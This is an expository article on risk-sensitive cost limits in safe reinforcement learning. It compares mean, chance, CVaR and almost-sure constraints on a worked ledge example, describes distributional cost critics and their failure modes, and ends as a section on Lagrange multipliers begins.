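# Risk-sensitive limits on cumulative cost in reinforcement learning

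## Random costs and four ways to limit them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and is usually a neural network. A policy may choose one fixed action for each state or give probabilities over several. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. An episode is one run from start to end, such as a delivery robot's trip across a warehouse.

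The robot should arrive quickly without hitting people. A designer could subtract points for collisions, but would have to guess in advance how many, and a fast enough robot would make up the lost points. Safe reinforcement learning usually tracks the unwanted outcome as a separate number, the cost, which might be 1 for every step on which the robot touches something and 0 otherwise. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) cites language models as a newer use, where training has to limit harmful or biased text while keeping the replies helpful.

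Write $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step $t$. The totals for one episode are

$$R=\sum_t r_t, \qquad C=\sum_t c_t .$$

$C$ is the episode cost, and the budget $d$ is the number that the limited quantity must not exceed. The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with a budget. With a single cost, the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

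$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C]\le d ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the model to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Altman proved that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that stays the same over time, though it may have to randomise. One action might overshoot the budget and another leave part of it unspent, and a mixture of the two can land on it exactly.

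Both surveys write these sums with discounting. A discounted sum multiplies the term $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1, so later terms count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost 100 steps away counts for 37% of its original size. A policy can therefore be trained on one measure of cost and tested on another. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, train with discounted sums, as the usual implementations do, but evaluate the policies on the undiscounted costs of whole episodes. Unless stated otherwise, $C$ means the undiscounted total.

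A budget on an episode's total cost differs from a limit on each step. A robot arm whose motors fail above a certain torque needs a per-step limit, because exceeding that torque once can wreck the hardware. An episode budget suits harms that accumulate or that can occur at any point in a long run.

### A ledge and a detour

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a short ledge or a longer detour. Crossing the ledge takes 100 steps, with a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step. A slip incurs a cost of 100 and ends the episode. The agent earns an average reward of 10 on the ledge, slips included. The detour has a reward of 6 and no cost. The cost budget is 25.

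The agent crosses safely only if it avoids a slip 100 times in a row, so the chance of a slip is

$$1-0.999^{100}\approx 9.5\% ,$$

and the mean cost is 9.5% of 100, or 9.5. No crossing ever costs 9.5, of course. About 90.5% of crossings cost nothing, and the other 9.5% cost four times the budget. (Discounting at $\gamma=0.99$ would lower the mean to about 6.1, since a slip on the last step would count as only 37.)

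Tetteh and Fleming illustrate the same problem with a policy that costs nothing in 90 episodes out of 100 and costs 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within their budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget.

### Where the spread comes from

Tetteh and Fleming list three sources of randomness in an episode: the initial state, the policy and the transitions. In the ledge example, all the randomness comes from the transitions, since the same step from the same place sometimes ends in a fall. If the ledge were wet on some mornings, the random initial state would add to the spread in cost. Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks also start randomly, with a new layout drawn at every reset. A policy that gives probabilities over actions adds randomness too. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the ledge and the detour slips in 4.8% of episodes,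 and part of the spread in its cost comes from the coin.

A policy's own randomness can cause a large share of the variation in cost. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) isolates this effect in a toy problem where each move left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and a move right stops both. If expected damage is limited to 5, the paper's optimal policy moves left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its damage averages 5, but that probability implies no damage in one episode out of six and more than 5 units in about one out of three. A policy that moves left five times and then right earns the same average reward and does 5 units of damage in every episode, though it has to count its moves, which the randomising policy does not. The limit on expected damage allows both policies and gives no reason to prefer the steady one.

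This kind of spread is called aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from chance and cannot be removed with more data, unlike epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) contrast flipping a coin with asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but a dictionary can settle only what the word means.

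A designer who knows that the slip rate on the ledge is 0.1% per step still cannot tell whether the next crossing will end in a fall, which is aleatoric uncertainty. A designer who has only watched 20 crossings without a slip also has epistemic uncertainty about the slip rate. If the chance of a slip were 9.5% per crossing, 20 crossings in a row would still be clean about 14% of the time, so the record is weak evidence that the ledge is safer than that.

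The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature to the data can separate two classes that had overlapped, so the learner can resolve uncertainty that had looked irreducible. A sensor that detected loose stones would do the same for some of the slips. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) connects the dispute to the old one between frequentists and Bayesians, since what counts as reducible depends heavily on what counts as knowledge. For a limit on episode cost, once we fix what the agent can observe, any spread that remains under a known environment is aleatoric. The four limits all describe that spread and take the distribution of $C$ as given. Epistemic uncertainty enters when someone has to estimate the distribution from a finite number of episodes.

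### Four limits, one ledge

Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, describe risk management as a procedure for shaping a distribution. A limit on cost has to pick some feature of the distribution to hold down, and the CMDP picks the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le d .$$

The ledge policy meets the limit, with an expected cost of 9.5 against a maximum of 25. It would still comply if a slip cost 260.

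A chance constraint limits how often the agent breaks the budget, whatever the size of the breach:

$$\mathbb{P}(C>d)\le\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon=10\%$ the ledge passes again, this time narrowly, because 9.5% of crossings exceed 25. The same condition has another form in terms of value at risk (VaR), the cost level that episodes exceed with at most a stated probability:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\{z:\mathbb{P}(C>z)\le\alpha\} .$$

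Requiring $\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C)\le d$ is the same as requiring $\mathbb{P}(C>d)\le\varepsilon$. On the ledge, the VaR at 10% is zero because fewer than one crossing in ten incurs any cost. Lengthening the ledge from 100 steps to 106 raises the chance of a slip to just over 10%, so the VaR jumps from 0 to 100 and the policy violates the limit.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, and the corresponding limit is

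$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d .$$

Of 1,000 crossings, about 95 end in a slip. The worst 100 consist of those 95 and five clean ones, so their average cost is about 95 (the exact figure is 95.2). This is almost four times the limit, so the ledge fails. An estimate from a small sample can be well off. Tetteh and Fleming run each policy for 100 episodes and average the ten most expensive. If only six of 100 ledge crossings happened to end in a slip, this method would give 60.

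The strictest limit covers every episode, or in the language of probability theory holds almost surely:

$$\mathbb{P}(C\le d)=1 .$$

The ledge fails here too, and a safer ledge would fail as well unless the chance of a slip were exactly zero.

| What the limit applies to | Value on the ledge | Limit | Verdict | Best average reward under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 9.5 | 25 | passes | 10 |
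| Probability of exceeding the budget | 9.5% | 10% | passes | 10 |
| Average of the worst 10% of episodes | 95.2 | 25 | fails | 7.05 |
| Every episode | up to 100 | 25 | fails | 6 |

The 7.05 comes from a policy that chooses at random, taking the ledge in 26% of episodes and the detour in the rest. It slips in 2.5% of episodes, so the worst tenth of its episodes have an average cost of 25, which equals the budget. Whether this is acceptable is debatable, because anyone the robot meets when it takes the ledge still faces the full 9.5% chance of a slip. The CVaR of the episode cost treats the random choice of route like any other source of chance.

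Some of the limits imply others. A policy that meets the budget in every episode also meets the CVaR limit. A policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the average limit and a chance constraint with $\varepsilon=\alpha$, because the mean of the worst tenth is at least as high as both the overall mean and the VaR, the cost at which that tenth begins. Neither the average limit nor the chance constraint implies the other. If a slip cost 1,000, the ledge would still satisfy the chance constraint at 9.5%, but its mean cost would rise to 95, above the budget. If the ledge were twice as long and a slip still cost 100, the mean would be 18, within the budget, but 18% of crossings would exceed it.

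The ledge scores 9.5 on one limit and 9.5% on the other only because of how the example is set up. Wachi and colleagues state that, in general, the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states. The two are equal on the ledge because a slip ends the episode and so can happen only once. Where an agent can hit an obstacle, carry on and hit it again, the expected number may be much higher than the probability, so limiting the expected number is a cautious substitute for the chance constraint.

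### A formula for the tail average

CVaR looks awkward to compute, since one apparently has to find the worst tenth before averaging it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round this while working on investment portfolios. With $\alpha$ as the worst fraction, their formula reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\left\{\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]\right\},$$

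where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In words: choose a threshold $\nu$, work out by how much episodes overshoot it on average (counting those below it as zero), divide by $\alpha$, and add the threshold back. The lowest total that any threshold can give is the CVaR.

Raising $\nu$ by one unit increases the first term by 1 and decreases the second by $\mathbb{P}(C>\nu)/\alpha$, because every episode above the threshold now overshoots by one unit less. The sum therefore decreases as long as more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes lies above $\nu$, and it reaches its minimum at the VaR. At that threshold, all of the overshoot comes from the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, so dividing the expected overshoot by $\alpha$ gives their average overshoot. Adding $\nu$ gives their average cost.

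For the ledge with $\alpha=10\%$, any threshold between 0 and 100 gives

$$\nu+\frac{0.0952\,(100-\nu)}{0.1}\approx 95.2+0.048\,\nu .$$

The formula gives 97.6 at a threshold of 50 and its minimum, 95.2, at a threshold of 0. The CVaR is therefore 95.2, and the VaR is the minimizing threshold, 0.

This formula replaces a statement about the tail with an ordinary average that has one extra number to adjust, the threshold $\nu$. Sampled episodes can be used to estimate the average, and the function to minimise is convex in $\nu$, so a search over thresholds cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. A constraint is easier to handle because the search doesn't have to reach the minimum. Every threshold gives a value at or above the CVaR, so a policy satisfies the limit if any threshold brings the expression down to $d$. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile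 Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses this fact to search for the policy and the threshold together. Rockafellar and Uryasev also proved that the joint search is convex when the loss is convex in the decision, which is true for a portfolio but generally not for the parameters of a neural network.

The ledge exposes a trap in the definition. Rockafellar and Uryasev first defined CVaR as the average of losses at or above the VaR and assumed a loss distribution without jumps, leaving the rest to a later paper, which became *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). Ledge costs take only two values, 0 and 100. Every crossing costs at least the VaR of zero, so the average of costs at or above the VaR is just the overall mean, 9.5. The average of costs strictly above it is 100. Neither is the average of the worst tenth. The minimisation formula gives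 the right answer, and so does the version that Tetteh and Fleming use, which averages the quantiles of $C$ over the top fraction $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du ,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost level at quantile $u$.

Papers also use $\alpha$ in opposite ways. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and Tetteh and Fleming use it for the worst fraction, so 0.1 means the worst tenth. Rockafellar and Uryasev use a confidence level $\beta$, typically 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, and divide by $1-\beta$. Chow and colleagues divide by $1-\alpha$, which makes $\alpha$ a confidence level, but they describe the result as the average of the worst $\alpha$-fraction of losses. In their chance constraint, $\alpha$ is the cost threshold. A reader who confuses these conventions and puts $\alpha=0.1$ into a formula that divides by $1-\alpha$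 gets the average of the worst 90% of crossings, which is 10.6, and the ledge passes.

### Who wants which limit

The standard limit in the field is on average cost. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to how well it fits with existing methods for handling reward. Expected cost adds up over steps exactly as expected reward does, so an algorithm can weight cost by a Lagrange multiplier and train on the combined score. Well-known algorithms such as constrained policy optimization use the average limit.

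Researchers who favour CVaR care about how bad the worst episodes are. Chow and colleagues object that VaR does not measure how large costs are beyond its own level, which matters when a disaster is unlikely but would have a very high cost. Tetteh and Fleming want standard evaluations to report the worst tenth of episodes alongside the mean. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* also argues that such limits are simple to express once the agent learns the whole distribution of future cost.

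Chance constraints appeal most to engineers who want to avoid a clearly defined failure. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone at Caltech. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they note that robot safety requirements naturally take the form of a maximum probability of collision per episode. They show that, with a suitable cost function, a limit on average cost can imply such a requirement, but the two are not equivalent. Chow and colleagues, who study chance constraints alongside CVaR, do not discount costs in their chance constraints, arguing that in engineering a future threat is often as important as a present one.

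One reason to hold every episode to the budget is that, as *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* warns, a policy can be optimal under an average limit and still perform very poorly on safety once it is in use. Wachi and colleagues credit Sootla and colleagues with recent work on the cumulative version, in which no episode's total may exceed the budget. In the ledge example, the agent gives up 4 of 10 points of reward to meet this limit, and it can do so only because the detour is perfectly safe. If the detour had a one-in-a-million chance of the same fall, no policy that reaches the goal would satisfy the limit, though the change would make little difference under the other three limits.

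## How a critic learns the full distribution of future cost

The ledge is simple enough to work out on paper. A robot in a warehouse has to estimate its cost distribution from experience, and it needs an estimate at every step, because each action changes the cost still to come. A critic is a learned function, usually a neural network, that supplies one. An ordinary cost critic takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ and predicts a single number, the expected future cost

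$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big],$$

assuming that the policy chooses every later action.

The agent could estimate this number by running many episodes to the end and averaging. Bellman's equation, from 1957, lets it learn after every step instead:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[c+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the current step, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy chooses there. After each step, the agent adds that step's cost to the critic's discounted prediction for the next state. The sum is the target for the prediction made one step earlier, and training reduces the difference between the target and that prediction, called the temporal-difference error. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) uses Sutton and Barto's phrase "learn a guess from a guess"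 to describe this process.

### From an average to a distribution

For a limit on the average cost, $Q$ is enough. A limit on CVaR needs more information, because changing Bellman's equation to average the CVaRs of the next states gives wrong answers. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the ledge and the detour, and take $\alpha=5\%$. On the ledge, 9.5% of crossings end in a slip, so the worst 5% are all slips and the CVaR is 100. On the detour it is 0. The average of the two is 50. But an agent that tosses the coin slips in 4.8% of episodes, which almost fills the worst 5%, so the true CVaR is 95.2. It can't be calculated from the two CVaRs alone, because they don't include how often the agent slips on the ledge.

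A distributional critic keeps that information. Let $Z(s,a)$ be the discounted future cost itself, a random quantity whose mean is $Q(s,a)$. At the start of an episode, and without discounting, it is the episode cost $C$. The distributional Bellman equation is

$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}c+\gamma\,Z(s',a').$$

The $D$ stands for equality in distribution, meaning that both sides take each possible value with the same probability. They can still differ in any particular episode, just as two fair coins have the same distribution but land differently half the time.

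Three things on the right-hand side can be random: the cost of the step, the next state and action, and the future cost from there on. The distribution for the present state is a mixture of the distributions at the possible next states, each shrunk towards zero by the factor $\gamma$, shifted by $c$ and weighted by the probability of that next state. Because of this mixing, the future cost from the present state would be random even if each next state led to a known cost, as long as those known costs differed.

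### The ledge, worked backwards

Let $p(k)$ be the probability of a slip when $k$ steps of the ledge remain, and leave out discounting. The agent either slips on the next step, with probability 0.001, or survives it and faces the remaining $k-1$ steps:

$$p(k)=0.001+0.999\,p(k-1),\qquad p(0)=0.$$

The probability that the future cost is 100 is 0.1% with one step left and 0.1999% with two. It reaches 1.0% with ten steps left, 4.9% with 50 and 9.5% with all 100. The future cost is always either 0 or 100, so a critic with those two values needs only one probability for each position, and the recursion recovers the 9.5% exactly.

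An ordinary critic does nearly the same arithmetic. Its recursion, $Q(k)=0.1+0.999\,Q(k-1)$, also ends at 9.5, but here 9.5 is only the mean cost.

An agent in training doesn't know that the chance of slipping on each step is 0.001 and has to learn it from crossings. On most steps it survives, and the target for $p(k)$ is the critic's current value of $p(k-1)$. About once in a thousand steps it slips, and the target is 1. With enough crossings, these targets average out to the right-hand side of the recursion.

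### Convergence for a fixed policy

A critic that learns from its own guesses might never settle. Bellemare and colleagues proved that exact updates do settle when the policy is fixed, provided that error is measured by the Wasserstein distance. Picture two distributions as heaps of sand along the cost axis. The distance (for $p=1$) is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves. In terms of quantiles,

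$$W_p(U,V)=\left(\int_0^1\big|F_U^{-1}(u)-F_V^{-1}(u)\big|^p\,du\right)^{1/p}.$$

Suppose a critic has the right slip probability, 9.5%, but predicts that a slip costs 99 instead of 100. Its Wasserstein distance from the true distribution is only 0.095, because 9.5% of the probability mass has to move by one unit. A critic that predicts a cost of 9.5 for every crossing has the right mean, but its distance is 17.2. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between distributions, ignores how close 99 is to 100.

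Let $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ stand for one round of updates, which replaces a guess in every state by the right-hand side of the distributional equation. Let $\bar d$ be the largest Wasserstein distance between two guesses over all states and actions. The theorem is

$$\bar d(\mathcal{T}^\pi Z_1,\mathcal{T}^\pi Z_2)\le\gamma\,\bar d(Z_1,Z_2).$$

When $\gamma<1$, the update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer by at least a fixed factor. Adding $c$ shifts both guesses equally, multiplying by $\gamma$ shrinks every gap between them, and mixing cannot widen the largest gap. The update leaves the true distribution unchanged, so every other guess moves towards it. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound on the error halves about every 69 rounds. With $\gamma=1$, the theorem guarantees only that the error does not grow. The guesses still converge in the ledge example because no crossing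 lasts more than 100 steps, so 100 rounds are enough for the exact answer to propagate back from the far end.

The theorem no longer applies when the policy changes along with the critic. Bellemare and colleagues give a counterexample in terms of reward, with one decision between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0. The second gives 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability, so it is better by 0.01 on average. Suppose the critic instead predicts 0.99 or −1.01 for the second action, an error of 0.02. An agent that picks the action with the higher predicted mean then picks the first, and the next update sets the prediction for the preceding state to exactly zero. The true reward from that state under the better action is about 1 away from zero in either case, so the error in the predicted distribution has grown from 0.02 to about 1, even though the predicted mean is off by only 0.01.

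The means still converge in this setting, at the usual rate. The distributions may not, and if two actions are tied, a bad tie-breaking rule can make them alternate forever. In the ledge example, the two routes are nearly tied when the agent subtracts 0.42 from its reward for each unit of cost, since the ledge and the detour then both score about 6. A tiny change in the critic can then switch the route, changing the chance of a slip from 9.5% to zero or back. Bellemare and colleagues left open whether such instability arises in practice.

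### Fixed costs, learned probabilities

A network can output only a finite list of numbers, so a distributional critic must represent a distribution with such a list. Bellemare and colleagues' C51 algorithm fixes the possible values in advance at 51 evenly spaced points, called atoms, and the network outputs a probability for each. For Atari games the atoms ran from −10 to 10. The agent still chose its actions by the mean alone, yet it outscored the best earlier agents on a benchmark of 57 games.

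Target values rarely fall exactly on an atom. With atoms at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, a discounted target of $0.99\times100=99$ falls between 90 and 100. C51 projects it onto the grid by splitting its probability between these two atoms according to closeness, so 90% goes to 100 and 10% to 90. Training then fits the network to the projected probabilities, as in classification with one class per atom. Any target beyond the end of the grid counts as the last atom. The designer therefore has to know the worst possible cost beforehand, because if the grid stopped at 50, every slip would count as a cost of 50.

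The split preserves the mean but adds spread. On the ledge with $\gamma=0.99$, the true discounted cost of a slip lies between 37 and 100, depending on when it happens. A critic with only two atoms, 0 and 100, represents the cost of a crossing as a 6.1% chance of 100. This gives the correct mean of 6.1, but it puts the average of the worst 5% of crossings at 100, when the true figure is 79. More atoms reduce the distortion but do not remove it. In Atari games with no built-in randomness, Bellemare and colleagues were surprised to find that the learned distributions often looked like bell curves, which they attributed to discounting combined with a grid of atoms.

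The quantities limited in the previous section are easy to compute from the atoms. The mean is the sum of each atom times its probability. The VaR is the highest atom for which the total probability of that atom and all higher ones exceeds $\alpha$. The CVaR is the average over the highest-cost fraction $\alpha$ of the distribution, counting only as much of the VaR atom's probability as is needed to bring the total to $\alpha$.

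### Fixed probabilities, learned costs

The convergence theorem uses the Wasserstein distance, but Bellemare and colleagues showed that training the critic to minimise that distance does not work with sampled data. The ledge example shows why. Let the critic's slip probability be $\mu$. Its distance from a single clean crossing is $100\mu$, and its distance from a single slip is $100(1-\mu)$. Because 90.5% of crossings are clean, the average distance is smallest at $\mu=0$, so the critic would learn that slips never happen.

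Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, got round the problem by reversing the roles of costs and probabilities. Their algorithm, QR-DQN, gives each of $N$ values the same probability, $1/N$, and lets the values move. The $i$-th value estimates the quantile at the midpoint of its slice of probability,

$$\hat\tau_i=\frac{2i-1}{2N},$$

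because those are the $N$ values closest to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance. No one has to choose a range of costs beforehand.

The critic learns each value by quantile regression, a method that *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) traces to a 1978 paper by Koenker and Bassett. If $u$ is a sampled cost minus the current estimate, the loss for quantile level $\tau$ is

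$$\rho_\tau(u)=\begin{cases}\tau\,u & \text{if } u\ge 0,\\ (1-\tau)\,|u| & \text{if } u<0.\end{cases}$$

With $\tau=0.95$, each unit of distance between the estimate and a sample adds 0.95 to the loss if the sample is above the estimate, but only 0.05 if it is below. Raising the estimate brings it closer to the samples above and moves it further from those below, so the loss is lowest when 19 samples lie below for every one above, which is the 95% quantile. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this loss is minimized on average at the correct quantile even when the samples come one at a time.

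In reinforcement learning, the samples come from the next state. Each of its $N$ values is discounted and added to the cost of the step, and the result is a target for each of the $N$ values at the current state. Dabney and colleagues also tried a smoothed version, the quantile Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and became the usual choice. They proved that with the plain loss and a fixed policy, a round of updates followed by projection onto $N$ quantiles is still a contraction. Repeated rounds therefore converge to a single answer, but it may not be the true distribution.

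The gap can be large when harm is rare at each step. If the ledge critic had 32 quantiles and trained on the total costs of complete crossings, its top three values would settle at 100 and the other 29 at 0, for a mean of 9.4. Training it one step at a time instead makes all 32 values 0. With one step left, the chance of a slip is 0.1%, so the cost is 0 at the highest of the 32 levels, 98.4%, and at every level below it. With two steps left, the target is again 0 with probability 99.9%, so all the values become 0 there too, and the same happens at every earlier step. The critic therefore rates the ledge as safe as the detour. It would need more than 500 quantiles for the highest level to be high enough to capture the 0.1% chance of a slip at the last step. Smoothing the loss lets the slip cost affect the values a little, by an amount that depends on the smoothing. C51 still counts the slip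 in its expected cost because its projection preserves the mean.

The mean of a quantile critic's distribution is the plain average of its $N$ values, and the rules for VaR and CVaR are those for atoms, with every probability equal to $1/N$. The tail may not contain a whole number of values. A tenth of 32 values is 3.2, so CVaR over the worst tenth should give the three highest values full weight and the fourth-highest a weight of 0.2. On the ledge, with the critic trained on complete crossings, this gives a CVaR of 93.8, while averaging the top four values equally would give 75.

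### The quantile level as an input

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, removed the fixed list of levels. Their network, the IQN, takes the level $\tau$ as an extra input alongside the state and returns the cost at that quantile, $Z_\tau(s,a)$. One network thus holds the whole quantile curve. Each update draws random levels $\tau$ for the present state and $\tau'$ for the next, computes

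$$\delta=c+\gamma\,Z_{\tau'}(s',a')-Z_\tau(s,a)$$

for every pair, and applies the quantile Huber loss at level $\tau$. The accuracy of the curve now depends on the size and training of the network and no longer on the number of outputs. On the ledge the curve is flat at 0 up to a level of 0.905 and flat at 100 above it, and the network has to learn the step between them.

Given the level $\tau=1-\alpha$, the critic outputs the VaR. Averaging its outputs over levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 estimates the mean, and drawing the levels uniformly between $1-\alpha$ and 1 instead estimates the CVaR. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses this CVaR estimate of future cost to train policies under a tail limit.

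*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), by Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, uses the same reading and proves a bound on its error. If $\delta$ is now the root-mean-square error of the learned curve over all levels, the CVaR is off by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\alpha}} .$$

The bound is about $3.2\,\delta$ for the worst tenth of outcomes and $10\,\delta$ for the worst hundredth. The factor grows because a curve can be accurate nearly everywhere and still have all its error in the tail. Computing $\delta$ requires the true distribution, so the bound is of little use as a safety check. It does show why a small overall error is weaker evidence of an accurate tail estimate when a designer sets the limit further into the tail.

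### A mean and a variance

A more economical critic predicts two numbers, the mean $Q$ and the variance $V$, and assumes that future cost follows a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. The variance has a Bellman equation of its own. If the state and action determine the cost of the current step, it is

$$V(s,a)=\gamma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',a')\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big[Q(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

The first term is the average variance remaining after the next step. The second is the variance caused by the step itself, which may lead to states with different expected costs. If the fall from the ledge is treated as its own state, where the agent incurs the cost of 100, the two equations give the exact mean (9.5) and standard deviation (29.3).

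The idea is much older than neural critics. Mandl took up the subject in *On the variance in controlled Markov chains* (1971), and *Second order optimality in Markov decision chains* (2017) credits him, Jaquette and Sobel with starting the systematic study of variance in total reward. In *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes* (1982), Sobel gave formulas for the variance and higher moments of a discounted sum and discussed the obstacles to using the variance formula in an algorithm that maximises the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

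Choosing a policy this way is much harder than evaluating a fixed one. Ordinary dynamic programming relies on the best overall plan containing the best plan from each later state. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) explains that this principle fails for variance, which is nonlinear in the probabilities because it includes the square of the mean. The paper also shows that some versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes* replaces the dynamic programming recursion with nonlinear programs over how often the agent visits each state and takes each action.

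Yang and colleagues also build a Gaussian cost critic, with separate networks for $Q$ and $V$. With $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ as the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, it yields both tail measures in closed form:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha=Q+\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\sqrt{V},\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=Q+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V}.$$

For the worst tenth, the multiplier of $\sqrt V$ is 1.28 for the quantile and 1.75 for the CVaR. The Gaussian suits costs that add up from many small independent amounts. It fits the ledge poorly, giving a CVaR of 61 when the true value is 95 and assigning a probability of 37% to costs below zero. In a simulated task with two clusters of cost, Yang and colleagues found that a policy trained with the Gaussian critic violated its tail limit.

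The following table compares the representations on the undiscounted ledge with $\alpha=10\%$, supposing that each critic trains as well as its form allows.

| Critic | Mean | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 9.5 | 0 | 95.2 |
| Atoms at 0, 10, …, 100 | 9.5 | 0 | 95.2 |
| 32 quantiles, trained on complete crossings | 9.4 | 0 | 93.8 |
| 32 quantiles, trained one step at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
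| Implicit quantiles | 9.5 | 0 | 95.2 |
| Gaussian | 9.5 | 47.1 | 61.0 |

The ledge example favours the atoms because both possible costs lie on the grid. It also favours the implicit network, which in practice would learn the step in the curve only approximately.

### Chance and ignorance

Bellemare and colleagues stress that the distribution $Z$ describes the randomness of the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about that environment. A wide predicted distribution therefore does not mean that the critic is unsure. In the terms of the previous section, $Z$ represents aleatoric uncertainty and leaves out epistemic uncertainty.

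Take the designer who has watched 20 crossings without a slip. A critic that trained only on those crossings would put all its probability on a cost of 0. A critic that trained on a million trips along the detour would give the same output, and nothing in the distribution separates the well-supported prediction from the flimsy one. (Training several critics and comparing their answers can expose some of this ignorance.)

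The learned spread also reflects more than chance. Bellemare and colleagues note that it can arise even in deterministic games, because different situations can look the same to the agent, the policy changes during training, and the network makes approximation errors. In Pong, the exact moment of a reward depends on internal registers of the machine that the agent cannot observe. Their critic predicted two separate peaks, one for a reward still to come and one for a reward already received.

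Each distribution is also specific to one policy. If training makes the robot faster, the critic's predictions describe the old, slower robot until the critic has learned from new experience. $Z(s,a)$ covers only future cost, so a robot that has used most of its budget gets the same prediction as one that has used none, unless the state includes the cost so far.

### Choosing where a walking robot trains

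Most distributional cost critics are used to constrain a policy. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) use one at the robot maker ANYbotics to decide what a four-legged robot should practise. While the policy trains in simulation on stairs, slopes and obstacles, a critic with 32 quantiles predicts the distribution of discounted future cost. The cost rises when the torso tilts too far, the legs fold close to the body, or a thigh or shank hits something. The training program averages the two highest quantiles, which represent the worst 6.25% of the predicted distribution, and trains the policy more on the terrain and random disturbances where this average is high. The reward and the policy's loss function are unchanged, and the finished robot runs without the critic.

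The predictions rank states well, though this doesn't show whether the predicted costs are the right size. In simulation, a collision of the robot's body followed within two seconds 6.9 times as often for the 10% of states with the highest predicted tail cost as for states in general. On real hardware, Ovinnikov and colleagues had robots walk over a 25 cm step 300 times for each training method. Robots trained with the critic hit a shank in 10.7% of crossings, compared with 29.0% for a method that chose terrain by how fast the policy was improving. Foot scuffs, which the cost did not include, rose from 14.3 to 29.0 per 100 crossings.

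It is less clear that the tail itself made the difference. When the program ranked terrain by the mean of the same 32 quantiles, its success rate in simulation was 90.4%, compared with 93.1% for the tail average. That 2.7-point gap varied by about as much between training runs, and Ovinnikov and colleagues do not claim that using the tail instead of the mean caused it.

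## The case for limiting average cost with a Lagrange multiplier

Limiting average cost requires only an ordinary critic, one that predicts the mean. Expected cost and expected reward are both weighted sums of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Most of the average limit's convenience comes from this property, which tail limits lack.

### Counting visits

The occupancy measure of a policy records these visits, discounting later ones:

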